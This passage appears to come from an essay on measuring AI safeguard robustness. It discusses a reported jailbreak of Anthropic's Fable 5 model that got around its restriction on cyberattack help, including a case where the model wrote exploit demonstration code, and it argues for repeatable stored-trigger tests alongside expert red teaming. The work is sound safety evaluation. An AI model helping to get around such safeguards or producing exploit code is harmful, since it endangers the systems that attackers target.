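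The security expert Bruce Schneier took a different view, pointing out in *Anthropic's Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days* (2026) that Anthropic had presented the model as unable to help with cyberattacks and that the restriction had lasted only days. He and Anthropic could both be right about the facts. Fable 5's safeguard had failed if any bypass counts as a failure, but the Amazon report didn't show a failure if that requires one method to unlock most of what the safeguard protects.

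Some evidence supports Anthropic's claim that the harm was small. Willison (2026) quotes an article in *The Atlantic* in which Katie Moussouris, who heads a cybersecurity company, described reading the government's report at Anthropic's request. Anthropic didn't pay her, and she concluded that the model was working as intended for defensive security work.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) added that less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities. It also disclosed that in one case Fable 5 had written code showing how to exploit a vulnerability, which the company's first statement had not mentioned. According to Anthropic, every other model it tested could produce the same demonstration.

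Anthropic's definition is weak because it puts no numbers on "very broadly" and "a wide range". In the bounty programmes, participants knew how many queries had to be answered and in how much detail. The statement on Fable 5 gave no such criteria, so outsiders couldn't tell how much broader the Amazon method would have had to be. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the answer.

Anthropic later proposed a more gradual scale for cybersecurity jailbreaks, which rates each one on how much ability it adds, how many different tasks it works on, how little effort it takes to use and how easy it is to obtain. Counting tasks treats universality as a matter of degree, as with universal triggers. The proposal is an early draft, but it would at least make disagreements more specific.

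The US government lifted its order on June 30, after Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time. That figure again measures success against one known attack. The classifier also flags harmless coding requests more often.

### The case for trigger tests

Expert red teaming is better at finding serious weaknesses in deployed systems, but is expensive and hard to repeat. Sharma and colleagues paid participants $95,000, and Anthropic paid another $55,000 in prizes for the public challenge.

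OpenAI notes that many of its red teamers build up knowledge and techniques over successive launches. As they get better at finding flaws, the time they need to find a jailbreak might fall from 20 hours one year to five the next, even if the safeguards haven't become weaker.

The procedure can also change within a study. Before testing their last two systems, Cunningham and colleagues raised the maximum reward to $35,000, replaced four of the eight queries and gave participants sample queries with grading rubrics. These changes were sensible ways to find more flaws, but they make it harder to tell whether a different result came from the safeguard or the test.

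Developers can repeat the same trigger test on every version of a model, including many that they would never pay experts to attack. With ten stored triggers and 270 requests, each test requires 2,700 responses, and the settings and judge can stay the same. If the success rate rises from 2% to 15%, the model has probably got worse in some way, and the saved responses show which requests are affected.

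A falling success rate is harder to interpret because the developer may have patched the model against the stored triggers. A tester who has the model's weights can check for this by also running new searches on each version, with the same search procedure and budget. If the stored triggers stop working but new searches succeed as often as before, the model has become resistant to those particular strings but is otherwise about as vulnerable as it was.
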